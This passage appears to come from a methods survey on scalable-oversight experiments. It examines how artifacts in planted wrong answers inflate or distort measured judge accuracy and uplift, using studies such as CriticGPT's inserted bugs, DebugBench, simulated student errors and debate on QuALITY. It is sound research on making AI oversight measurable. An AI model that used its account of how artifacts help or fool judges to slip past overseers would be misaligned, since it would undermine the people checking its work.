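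The judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the wrong answers. For 200 of the pairs, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers from the same instructions GPT-4o had been given. Every judge was less accurate on the pairs with Claude's answers, by 17.8 points on average, although an automatic check rated the two sets as equally subtle. GPT-4o's wrong answers may have contained artifacts that Claude's lacked, or their errors may have been easier to spot. Recognising its own style did not seem to help GPT-4o, which ranked sixth of the seven judges on the full set of pairs.

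### When longer answers deserve higher scores

A correlation between length and score can look like the same bias when it isn't. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from national exams in Taiwan, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times, using the official answer and the scoring criteria where the exam boards had published them.

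Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to get higher scores. For each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answers fall in the same order whether ranked by length or by score.

The pattern did not hold between the two writers. Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's (around 520 characters against 230), but the two averaged 87.5% and 86.8% of full marks. Luna's average rose from 79.0% to 93.4% as its reasoning effort increased, while the length of its answers stayed about the same. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded completeness. An answer that covers more of the required points is usually both longer and better.

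Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why a correlation between a judge's scores and answer length is weak evidence that the judge relies on length. Zhu built 210 short answers, each containing some of ten required points, sometimes with a different statement on the same sub-topic in place of a missing point. The number of sentences correlated with the number of correct points at 0.63. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore give scores that correlate with length at 0.63 without paying any attention to length. Zhu didn't test whether the actual judge used length.

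Lin's comparison between writers is also weaker evidence than an experiment that alters the answers. Its suggestion that length has no effect depends on the two models' answers being equally good, and no human graded them to confirm this. If Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse, a preference for length could have raised them to the same average. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, by contrast, the researchers know which answer is wrong because they planted the error.

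The judges' access to the official answer may matter more. On 12 of the questions, Lin first removed the scoring criteria, then the official answer as well. Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer raised scores by 7.4% of full marks and reduced agreement between judges from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Lin did not repeat the comparison of lengths without the official answer, though judging without it is much closer to an oversight experiment.

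Judges may rely on length mainly when they can't check the answer, which would fit the results of both studies. The judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* had no official answer. Padding had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini, the least accurate of the seven, and the smallest on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate. But these models differ in many other ways. A better test would give the same judge the same padded pairs with and without the official answer.

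### Evidence about human judges

Researchers have tested people less often than models, and mostly to study related questions. *STARC* (2020) had people answer reading-comprehension questions without the passage.

The items had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. People scored 32.1% on OneStopQA, a new dataset, and 39.5% on RACE, an older one, which suggests that question design affects how much the options give away.

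Such success does not necessarily come from artifacts. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) found that when most people answered a question correctly without the text, the main reason was that it concerned something widely known. Balepur and colleagues similarly saw in the models' traces that the models often relied on knowledge to answer.

Tone can mislead people. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers prompted models to answer more or less assertively and compared the errors that crowd workers reported with those that experts found. The crowd workers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. But asking for less assertive answers also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the comparison doesn't isolate tone as well as rewriting the same answer in different tones would.

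People ignored another kind of cue. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people rated answers that were identical except for an added marker, such as one suggesting that the answer was popular or came from an authority. The markers did not shift the ratings by more than 0.30 points in either direction. The study used an equivalence test, which can provide evidence that a difference is smaller than a chosen margin, whereas a standard test can only fail to find a difference. The same markers lowered the scores that AI judges gave, so results from AI judges may not apply to people.

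None of these four studies changed an artifact in a constructed wrong answer and measured whether people's verdicts changed, so they leave open how much artifacts contribute to human judges' accuracy in oversight experiments.

### Learning which way a cue points

A cue improves a judge's accuracy only if the judge interprets it correctly. In the padded pairs, the longer answer was always wrong, so a judge who knew this could have scored 100% without reading either answer. But GPT-4o-mini did much worse on these pairs than on the plain ones.

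Judges already have some of these expectations. Zotos and colleagues describe the strategies of experienced test-takers, known as test-wiseness, which include eliminating absurd options and choosing an option that covers all the others known to be correct. These strategies help on tests whose writers make the usual mistakes but may be useless or harmful on other material.

Feedback can correct people's wrong expectations about AI-generated text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 native Czech speakers read pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and judged which was which. One group learned the correct answer after every pair, and the other got no feedback until the end. Participants started with mistaken beliefs, for example about how rigid or readable AI-generated text is. Those who received immediate feedback became more accurate, and their confidence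 matched their accuracy better.

The same could happen in an oversight experiment that tells judges after each item whether they were right, as *STARC* did in its guessing task. Suppose the longer answer is wrong in 60% of all pairs. There is a 76% chance that it will be wrong in more than half of 20 pairs with feedback, so a judge who kept count would probably learn the right rule. If it is wrong in 70% of all pairs, the chance is 95%. Few people keep count, and they have many other features to consider, so they will usually need more than 20 items.

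Judges can learn an artifact more easily when the wrong answers resemble one another, as they do when a single model writes them all from one prompt. Researchers can look for this learning by comparing judges' accuracy on early and late items. If judges improve only on the constructed errors, they have probably learned an artifact, because getting better at checking answers should also help them catch naturally occurring errors.

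## Blind discrimination tests

An experimenter can check for artifacts before any judge takes part. In a blind discrimination test, people or classifiers see an unlabeled mix of constructed and comparison items and try to tell which are which. How to interpret their success or failure depends on the choice of comparison items.

### Choosing the comparison items

The easiest test mixes constructed wrong answers with correct ones, but testers who can check the answers will do well without noticing any artifact. In the heater example, anyone who knows the figure for water will pick out the edited solution because it is wrong. A high score can therefore come from artifacts, flaws or both. A low score is more informative because it means the testers found neither.

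If constructed wrong answers are mixed with naturally occurring ones, testers can't identify the constructed ones just by finding an error, because every item has one. For example, an experimenter could mix the edited solutions with solutions by students who mistakenly used 2.1 instead of 4.2. Any difference that testers find must come from how the two sets arose, but it may still not be an artifact. If editors mostly plant wrong constants and students mostly forget to convert units, testers can separate the sets by the type of flaw. The experimenter can remove that clue by matching the sets by type of flaw.

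The third option is to edit correct answers without making them wrong and mix them with unedited correct answers. An editor could change 60 litres to 50 in the heater question and carry the change through the solution, which then gives 6,300 kilojoules and 35 minutes. Neither set contains a flaw, so testers can succeed only by noticing traces of editing, such as a splice. The harmless edits have to resemble the harmful ones in size and position. Even then, a low score doesn't show that the harmful edits leave no traces, because a false statement can conflict with the rest of a text in ways that a true one doesn't.

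| Constructed items | Comparison items | What testers can use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Flaws and artifacts |
| Wrong answers | Naturally occurring wrong answers | Artifacts and differences in the kind of flaw |
| Correct answers with harmless edits | Untouched correct answers | Traces of editing |

### Scoring the testers

Two rates describe a tester's performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of constructed items that the tester calls constructed. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of comparison items that the tester calls constructed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the tester's accuracy on the two sets:

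balanced accuracy = (H + (1 − F)) / 2

It equals 50% for anyone who guesses, even when one set is much larger than the other, so it doesn't need to be compared with the majority class.

Psychologists often use a different measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The measure is based on a model in which each item gives the tester a weaker or stronger impression that it was constructed, and the tester says "constructed" when that impression passes a cut-off. If the impressions from the two sets follow normal curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but not d′.

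These three invented testers have the same balanced accuracy:

| Tester | Hits | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no leaning either way | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Calls most items constructed | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 |
| Calls nearly everything constructed | 95% | 75% | 60% | 0.97 |

The last tester perceives the largest difference between the sets but is too suspicious, and would reach a balanced accuracy of about 69% with a better cut-off. Readers can't calculate either measure if an experimenter reports only one of the two rates.

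### Using a classifier as the tester

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to use a classifier to test whether two equal-sized sets of items come from the same source. The procedure is the same as for the answer-only baseline, except that the classifier sees the whole item and predicts which set it came from. The last step is to calculate the p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least as high as the measured one if the two sets come from the same source. This calculation uses the standard error of guessing, which is √(0.25/n) for n test items.

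Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference that is really there:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

In this formula, ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy lies above 1/2, α is the accepted risk of a false positive, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With α at 5%, the test needs about 67 items to reach 80% power if the classifier's true accuracy is 65%, and about 620 if it is 55%.

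Training and test items must be separate, and a more flexible classifier needs more training data, so it leaves fewer items for the test. This matters little when the two sets being compared differ greatly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared five pairs of categories of machine-learning papers, with 138 to 394 test items per pair, and their neural network detected the difference essentially every time. Planted and natural errors in the same kind of program are presumably much more alike than papers on different subjects.

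To find out how the sets differ, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the items the classifier labelled most confidently and the features it relied on most.

### The best score anyone could reach

A tester sorts the items into two groups, those they call constructed and the rest. The difference H − F is the share of constructed items in the first group minus the share of comparison items in it. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference that any way of sorting could produce. It is 0 when the two sets have identical distributions and 1 when they have nothing in common. Balanced accuracy can be rewritten as 1/2 + (H − F)/2, so it follows that

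best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves this using Le Cam's lemma, a standard result, and *Mimic and Classify* (2018) lists an equivalent statement as folklore.

Suppose testers can see only whether an answer is short, medium or long. Of the constructed answers, 20% are short, 30% medium and 50% long. Of the natural answers, 40% are short, 30% medium and 30% long. The best rule is to call long answers constructed, which gives 50% hits and 30% false alarms. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore 0.20, and no tester can exceed 60% balanced accuracy using length alone.

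The total variation distance (TV) is unknown in a real experiment, but any tester's accuracy gives a lower bound on it. As *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) explains, that bound is the tester's accuracy on one set plus its accuracy on the other, minus 1. A tester with a true balanced accuracy of 70% therefore shows that the TV is at least 0.40. A tester at 50% gives a bound of 0, which doesn't rule out a large TV, since a better tester might do much better.

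The total variation distance (TV) between constructed and naturally occurring wrong answers also limits how much a judge's behaviour can differ between the two sets, because a judge who accepts or rejects answers is sorting them, as the testers do. If the TV is 0.10, the judge's rejection rates on the two sets can differ by at most 10 percentage points, whatever artifacts the judge uses. However, the experimenter needs an upper limit on the TV to claim this guarantee, and the testers' results give only a lower limit.

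Testers should also see everything that judges will see. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* relies on the rule that processing two sets in the same way can't increase the total variation distance between them. Testers who see code without its comments or the question may therefore miss a difference that judges could find.

### OpenAI's classifiers for tampered code

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used classifiers to check the inserted bugs on which they had trained CriticGPT, their code critic. They had hired contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. In the paper's example, the original function creates several separate empty lists, but the edited version creates several references to a single list, so changing one list changes them all. The contractors explained each bug as if they had found it in a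 code review.

To discourage obvious bugs, the researchers gave the contractors access to an AI critic and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Otherwise, the contractor was supposed to introduce a trickier bug. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and themselves. They updated the contractors' critic twice during the project.

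The rule mainly removes bugs that the critic finds almost every time. If the critic catches a bug with probability c on each of three independent attempts, it misses the bug at least once, and the bug passes, with probability 1 − c³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes with probability 88%, and one that it catches 80% of the time passes with probability 49%. The rule may also remove some artifacts, since an awkward edit can make the bug easier for the critic to find, but it doesn't remove artifacts that the critic ignores.

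McAleese and colleagues then trained language models to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. To get the best possible classifier, they added good and bad code from other sources and chose the mixture that worked best on a validation set. The largest model had as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and the smallest had roughly a ten-thousandth of that. The small models struggled, and balanced accuracy rose smoothly with size. The researchers took this as confirmation that there was no trivial way to detect the inserted bugs.

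That conclusion is reasonable for crude cues, which a small model could learn. The improvement with size is harder to interpret because the comparison was between buggy and unedited code. Larger models understand programs better, so they may have found more of the bugs. They are also better at noticing lines that don't fit the style of the surrounding code, so they may have found more of the edits. Having the contractors also rewrite some lines without changing what the code did could have separated the two explanations, because a classifier that recognised editing would have flagged these programs too. McAleese and colleagues did not try this.

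McAleese and colleagues found that critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. More generally, the classifiers' scores did not predict the critics' performance especially well. The researchers concluded that training a classifier is not enough to draw out what a model knows about a flaw. Another possibility is that the classifiers and the critics were responding to different things. If the classifiers had succeeded mainly by finding bugs, they should have tended to fail on the bugs that critics also missed. A weak link between the two would be expected if the classifiers were partly recognising edits, but also if they had learned to find bugs badly.

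Length is another possible cue. In the data used to train the critics, tampered answers averaged 396 tokens and unmodified ones 313, a difference of 26%. Inserting a subtle bug rarely adds 80 tokens, and the questions were also longer for the tampered answers (110 tokens on average against 92), so the two sets seem more likely to have contained different tasks. The length difference would still help a classifier predict the label. Comparing each tampered program with its own original would remove it. The researchers describe the classifiers' training data as pairs of good and bad code, which suggests they may have made this comparison for some of the data, but the code they added from other sources could have introduced new differences.

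### Inserted bugs and bugs that raters found

The bugs that earlier raters had found in unmodified code, which McAleese and colleagues call human-detected, were less severe and easier for people to catch than the inserted ones. The researchers did not run a blind test on the two sets, but these differences would help a tester tell them apart.

The inserted and human-detected bugs also differed in type. The version of CriticGPT that used reinforcement learning without an extra search step did comparatively better on inserted bugs than on human-detected ones. According to McAleese and colleagues, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. A tester who knew which types were rare could partly separate the two sets without noticing any trace of editing.

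The way the researchers selected the bugs would also help a tester tell natural bugs from inserted ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes the human-detected bugs as naturally occurring, but the set contains only bugs that a person had already noticed. Contractors were supposed to replace any inserted bug that the critic caught too easily. A tester could therefore do well by calling the conspicuous bugs natural and the subtle ones inserted. Applying the same rule to the natural bugs, by keeping only those the critic misses at least once in three attempts, would reduce this difference but would not recover natural bugs that no rater noticed.

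### Two hundred programs and a mistaken comparison

Some researchers have tested whether experts can tell planted bugs from natural ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures whether models repair a program with small edits or rewrite most of it. To create each bug, the researchers have a model change one line of a correct program, and they keep the change only if the program then fails its tests. They make harder items by combining up to four of these bugs in one program.

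They were concerned that their findings might depend on these bugs being artificial, so they ran a blind test with 100 of their own programs and 100 from DebugBench, an earlier benchmark. The two sets had matching numbers of bugs and similar problems. Experts with more than five years of Python experience saw each task description and buggy program in random order and predicted whether the bug had occurred naturally or a language model had injected it.

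The experts were right on 110 of 200 programs (55.0%, 95% confidence interval 48.1% to 61.7%), which was not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.179). The researchers found no evidence that experts can reliably tell the benchmark's bugs from naturally occurring ones.

But the bugs in DebugBench are synthetic. For *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected correct solutions that users had posted on LeetCode, a website for programming exercises. They then gave GPT-4 each solution and a type of bug, and asked it to write a buggy version. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* uses DebugBench as the source of natural bugs a few paragraphs after describing it as synthetic.

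The correct answer was therefore "injected" for all 200 programs, but an expert who gave that answer for a DebugBench program was marked wrong. The 55% measures how well experts could separate two sets of bugs that language models had planted. The researchers also built the two sets in similar ways, discarding any program that still passed its tests and combining single bugs to make programs with several. The result is little evidence of whether either set resembles programmers' mistakes.

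Tian and colleagues tested the realism of their own bugs by having three programmers inspect a sample. In 93.2% of the cases, the bug met the requirement that it resemble one from real debugging work and come without obvious clues, such as a comment giving its location. This quality check did not include natural bugs for comparison.

Tian and colleagues also compared DebugBench with QuixBugs, a set of bugs from a programming challenge based on real situations. They showed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet pairs of bugs, one from each set, and asked which was more likely to occur in the real world. In 420 comparisons each, GPT-4 chose the DebugBench bug 57.1% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 53.1%. Tian and colleagues concluded that their bugs did not differ significantly from real ones. This conclusion is doubtful for GPT-4, because if the comparisons were independent, 57.1% is nearly three standard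 errors above an even split, so GPT-4 did respond to some difference between the sets. GPT-4 had also planted the DebugBench bugs itself and might well find its own idea of a typical bug convincing.

### Why a non-significant result is not enough

Even if the comparison programs had contained natural bugs, the p-value of 0.179 would not have shown that experts can't tell the two kinds apart. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result means a study found no evidence of a difference, which can happen when the difference is real but the study is too small to detect it.

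With 200 judgments, experts need at least 115 correct answers for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If their true accuracy were 55%, as it appeared to be, they would reach 115 only about a quarter of the time, so a study of this size would usually fail to detect their ability.

To support the claim that testers can't tell the sets apart, researchers need an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure called two one-sided tests. Researchers choose a margin based on the smallest effect that would matter to them, then test whether they can reject both that the true value is above the margin and that it is below it. At a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin (*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*).

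With a margin of 5 percentage points on either side of 50%, a result passes only if its 90% interval lies between 45% and 55%. The lower limit matters because testers who score well below 50% can tell the sets apart but have misjudged which is which. The interval for the experts' result runs from about 49% to 61%, so it fails. No result from 200 judgments could have passed, since even exactly 100 correct answers would have given an interval from about 44% to 56%.

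The number of judgments needed for this margin can be worked out as follows:

1. The standard error of the testers' accuracy is about 0.5/√n for n judgments.
2. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the measured accuracy, so the measured accuracy must be at least that far inside the margin.
3. Suppose the testers are really guessing. For a power of 80%, the measured accuracy may stray too far from 50% in at most 20% of studies, or 10% in each direction. This requires another 1.282 standard errors of room.
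4. The total, 2.927 standard errors, must fit within 0.05. So 2.927 × 0.5/√n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 860.

A margin of 10 points would need only about 215 judgments, close to the number in the study, but the interval from 49% to 61% extends slightly beyond that margin too. The calculation also assumes independent judgments. Ten experts judging the same 86 programs provide less information than judgments of 860 separate programs would, because a program that looks odd to one expert will probably look odd to others.

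The margin should depend on how large a difference the experiment can tolerate. If the best possible tester reached 55% accuracy, the total variation distance (TV) would be 0.10, and a judge's rejection rates on planted and natural errors could differ by up to 10 points. That may be too much for an experiment meant to measure an uplift of 5 points.

The experts' overall accuracy also doesn't show their hit and false alarm rates. They could have reached 55% with 55% hits and 45% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 0.25, or by rarely calling anything injected, with 15% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 0.61.

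### Generated errors that pass as students' errors

In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared model-generated errors with real ones. They wanted to test whether models could predict the mistakes students will make on a new exercise, which would interest teachers and designers of tutoring software. The real errors came from student submissions to 37 exercises in an introductory Java course. The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave wrong results.

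Keramati and colleagues asked five models to write programs for the same exercises, each with exactly one logical error that a student might plausibly make. They then measured how many changes it would take to turn each generated program into the most similar student program. With its best prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 16 changes, while GPT-5 averaged about 81. The blind test used only Claude's programs, so its results don't cover the other models.

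The blind test covered 205 student programs and 196 generated ones, which two annotators divided between them. For each program, the annotator judged whether a student or a model had written it, rated how plausible the error was as a beginner's mistake, and classified the type of error. The annotators had first practised on 43 other programs and agreed on definitions, but only one of them labelled each program in the main test, so the study has no measure of how far they agreed.

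The annotators attributed 164 of the 196 generated programs (83.7%) to students. Keramati and colleagues call this the deception rate and take it as a sign that the generated errors were hard to distinguish from real ones. They give no corresponding figure for the student programs.

Without that figure, it's impossible to say how well the annotators did. Their hit rate was 16.3%, the share of generated programs they attributed to a model. The false alarm rate could have been almost anything:

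| Student programs attributed to a model | Balanced accuracy | d′ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55.7% | 0.66 | The annotators rarely suspected a model, but usually for good reason |
| 16.3% | 50.0% | 0 | They could not tell the sets apart |
| 30% | 43.2% | −0.46 | They could tell them apart but had them the wrong way round |

The annotators may also have expected models to write correct code, and so attributed nearly every faulty program to a student. In that case, the deception rate would be high however artificial the errors looked. Given the hit rate, balanced accuracy could be at most 58.2%, which would require a false alarm rate of zero, but the hit rate sets no useful lower limit. Keramati and colleagues could calculate the false alarm rate from their existing data, because the annotators made the same judgment about the student programs.

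The study's annotators also rated the generated errors as more plausible than the real ones, with averages of 4.27 and 3.78 out of 5, a statistically significant difference. Readers who find generated errors more convincing are detecting a difference between the two sets, even if they draw the wrong conclusion from it. A tester who knew about this pattern could label the most plausible errors as generated.

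Keramati and colleagues explain the ratings by the kinds of errors in each set:

| Type of error | Student programs | Generated programs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition in an "if" or a loop | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary error, such as being off by one | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstanding of the problem | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misuse of a built-in method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Infinite loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
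| Variable used outside its scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Confusion about types | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Other, including several errors at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The model mostly produced single mistakes of the kind found in textbooks. Many of the students' programs contained several mistakes or used an approach that could never have worked. The plausibility scale gave higher scores to errors that looked like one recognisable misconception, so the students' programs scored lower.

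A simple rule based on these percentages can outperform the annotators. The rule labels a program as generated if its error belongs to one of the first three types in the table, and as a student's otherwise. It gets 85.1% hits and 51.7% false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 66.7%. That puts the TV between the two sets at around 0.33 or more, although this estimate is somewhat optimistic because the rule was chosen using the same data.

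The difference in error types is not an artifact by the definition used here, because it lies in the flaws themselves. But it affects any experiment that uses the generated programs in place of real ones, because the collection can be unrepresentative even if each program looks like something a student would write. A judge tested on the generated programs would see relatively few programs with several errors and no scope errors, which made up about one in twenty of the students' mistakes.

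## How artifacts distort measured overseer accuracy

Experimenters usually report a judge's performance as a single measured accuracy. If the judge sometimes uses artifacts to spot wrong answers, that accuracy combines its ability to detect artifacts with its ability to check answers, and only checking helps with errors that nobody planted.

### A model of measured accuracy

Suppose that a judge decides a share p of the items by using an artifact and is right on those items with probability a. On the other items the judge checks the answer and is right with probability c, the checking accuracy. The measured accuracy M is then

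M = pa + (1 − p)c

If the judge uses an artifact on 40% of the items, it might be right on 95% of those and on 65% of the rest, where it has to check the answer itself. The measured accuracy M would then be 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.77. The researchers would report 77%, but the same judge would be right only 65% of the time on equally difficult answers without artifacts.

Researchers who know only M can't work backwards to c, because the result depends on how often the judge used an artifact. If M is 0.77 and a is 0.95, the possibilities include these:

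| Share of items decided by an artifact | Checking accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 20% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 65% |
| 60% | 50% |

A judge in the last row can't check answers at all.

Artifacts can also mislead the judge. GPT-4o-mini, for example, got many more verdicts wrong when researchers padded the wrong answers. If a is 0.2, and p and c are the same as in the first example, M is only 0.47, so a judge who checks fairly well appears to be guessing.

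Under the formula, the judge uses artifacts equally often on easy and hard items, but a real judge is more likely to fall back on one after failing to check the answer. Suppose the judge knows the answer to 30% of the items and would otherwise guess, for a checking accuracy of 65%. If an artifact replaces the guess on 40% of the remaining items and is right 95% of the time, M is 0.30 + 0.70 × (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.78. The distortion is nearly the same as before.

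### What happens to uplift

The effect of artifacts on uplift cancels out only in special cases, even though the judge faces the same kind of items with and without the aid. The table shows four invented aids. The artifact is right 95% of the time in the first three and 20% of the time in the last.

| Effect of the aid | p | c | M | Reported uplift | Gain on items without artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
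| Improves checking | 0.4, unchanged | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.86 | 9 points | 15 points |
| Draws attention to the artifact | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.65, unchanged | 0.68 to 0.77 | 9 points | 0 |
| Does both | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.86 | 18 points | 15 points |
| Draws attention away from a misleading artifact | 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.65, unchanged | 0.47 to 0.605 | 13.5 points | 0 |

When an aid improves checking, the reported uplift is only 1 − p times the real gain, because the improvement affects only the 60% of items that the judge checks. In the version where the judge falls back on artifacts, the same improvement raises M by 9.6 points, so the shrinkage doesn't depend much on when the judge uses artifacts.

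An aid that only makes the artifact more noticeable also raises measured accuracy by 9 points. Researchers would therefore rate it equal to the aid that improves checking, although only the aid that improves checking would help with real errors.

If p and c change to p′ and c′, the uplift has two parts:

M′ − M = (1 − p′)(c′ − c) + (p′ − p)(a − c)

The first part of the measured gain comes from better checking, and the second from overseers using the artifact more or less often. For the aid that affects both, each part contributes 9 points. The total of 18 is close to the real gain of 15 only because the two distortions nearly offset each other.

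Some aids could plausibly change how often judges notice artifacts. Lim and colleagues compared six formats for reasoning traces and planted the errors, because it is hard to get the same natural error in every format. For HotpotQA questions, they used only the two formats in which they could change a fact cleanly, so edits may be easier to hide in some formats than in others. For instance, an editor has more chances to leave a mismatch in a format that states each number twice, which may make the format look like a better aid to checking than it is.

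In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested an extreme example of an aid that detects only mismatches, a program that checks whether the numbers in a scientific report match their sources. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but none of the 25 in which the report, file and log all contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

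In Dong's study, the disagreement was the flaw that the program was supposed to find. But suppose researchers wanted to test whether judges can recognise wrong results, and planted them by editing the report without updating the log. The program would help judges a lot on these reports, but not on an honest mistake that appeared in all three documents.

### Why an answer-only baseline can't simply be subtracted

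Subtracting judges' accuracy with the answers alone from their accuracy with the evidence can understate how well they check answers. The judge with p = 0.4, a = 0.95 and c = 0.65 scores 0.77 with the evidence. Without it, this judge can use the artifact on 40% of the items and has to guess on the rest, so the baseline is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. The difference is 9 points, but the judge's checking accuracy is 15 points above chance.

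Subtracting only the 18 points by which the baseline exceeds chance gives 59%, which is too low because the checking accuracy is 65%. The judge may have been able to check some of the items that the artifact decided, and subtraction doesn't count those. Dividing the remaining 9 points above chance by 1 − p, where p is the share of items the artifact decides, would recover the correct 15 points, but p can't be determined from the baseline. A baseline of 68% could mean that the artifact decides 36% of the items and is always right, or that it decides 60% and is right on 80% of them.

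The judge may also rely less on artifacts when it has the evidence. Suppose that p is 0.4 without the evidence and 0.1 with it. The baseline is still 0.68, and M is now 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68 as well. Subtracting the baseline from M gives zero, as if the judge had no ability to check. This could realistically happen, since Srikanth and Rudinger found that models trained on data with many artifacts could still use the context to override the artifacts.

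A baseline can also be too low, because some artifacts are visible only to a judge who has the evidence. For example, some true sentences in SNLI use only words from the premise. Part of a baseline score may also come from a useful skill, such as an experienced driver's sense that a stopping distance is too long. Subtracting the baseline would remove credit for that skill, even though it also catches honest mistakes.

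If researchers subtract the same baseline from the accuracy with the aid and the accuracy without it, they do not change the uplift, the difference between the two.

A baseline's name doesn't always describe what it measures. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with "answer-only evaluation", in which the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. Because the judge can check the answer, the score measures unaided judging rather than what the answers alone give away.

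### How well people do without the passage

Researchers rarely run an answer-only baseline with human judges, but Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They gave language models short science-fiction stories and had them argue for opposing answers to questions about the plot. Judges saw the question, the two answers and the arguments, but not the story. A program marked the quotations that matched the story exactly. In the baseline, judges saw only the question and the two answers.

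| What the judge saw | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| The same, with a consultant arguing for one answer | 78% | 54% |
| The same, with two debaters | 88% | 76% |

With two options, guessing would score 50%, so people did 10 points better than chance without any way to check the answers. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the judges agreed with one another, because their 480 judgements covered only 24 questions. If the judgements were independent, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and luck would be very unlikely to explain the excess. If everyone chose the same answer to each question, there would in effect be only 24 judgements, with a standard error of 10 points, and the excess could be due to which questions the researchers happened to pick. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two values.

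If the excess is real, it could come from artifacts in the answers. The questions come from *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to write ten questions about each text, with four options per question. Writers earned a bonus when unhurried readers got a question right but most people who could see the text for only 45 seconds got it wrong. This encouraged difficult distractors, but no bonus specifically rewarded making the options uninformative on their own.

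Pang and colleagues also trained models on the questions and options without the texts. The best one answered 43.3% of the questions correctly, and 38.2% of the hard half, compared with 25% for guessing. On the full test set, the same model was only 12.1 percentage points more accurate with relevant excerpts.

The hard questions most closely match those in the debate experiment. A model that could identify the answer to 17.6% of them and guessed on the rest would score 38.2% with four options and about 59% with two. That is close to the 60% that people scored, but the agreement may be accidental, because Khan and colleagues filtered the questions more strictly and kept only the distractor that readers had rated most tempting, so the options should have given away less.

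Ordinary knowledge of stories could also explain part of the excess. One of the dataset's easier questions asks for a character's greatest fear, and the options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever. Someone who reads a lot of science fiction may correctly dismiss disappointment as too mild. Whether that counts as using an artifact depends on why the option is there. If the writer needed a fourth option and added a weak one, the weakness is an artifact of how the distractor was constructed. But the same knowledge of stories might also help a judge catch an honest reader's mistake.

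Pang and colleagues ruled out one simple cue, word overlap. Always choosing the option that shares the most words with the text scores 26.6%, about the same as guessing.

The AI judges' 48% accuracy doesn't show that the options were uninformative. It was measured on a different set of 47 questions, so its standard error is about 7 points. These judges also had no training on the dataset, unlike the models that Pang and colleagues tested.

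In an earlier debate study on the same dataset, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) concluded that judges could almost never guess the answers from prior knowledge. They asked judges how likely each answer was before the debate began. In 91% of debates, the judges put the probability between 45% and 55%, and in 97% between 35% and 65%. If those probabilities were accurate, guessing could have scored at most about 57%.

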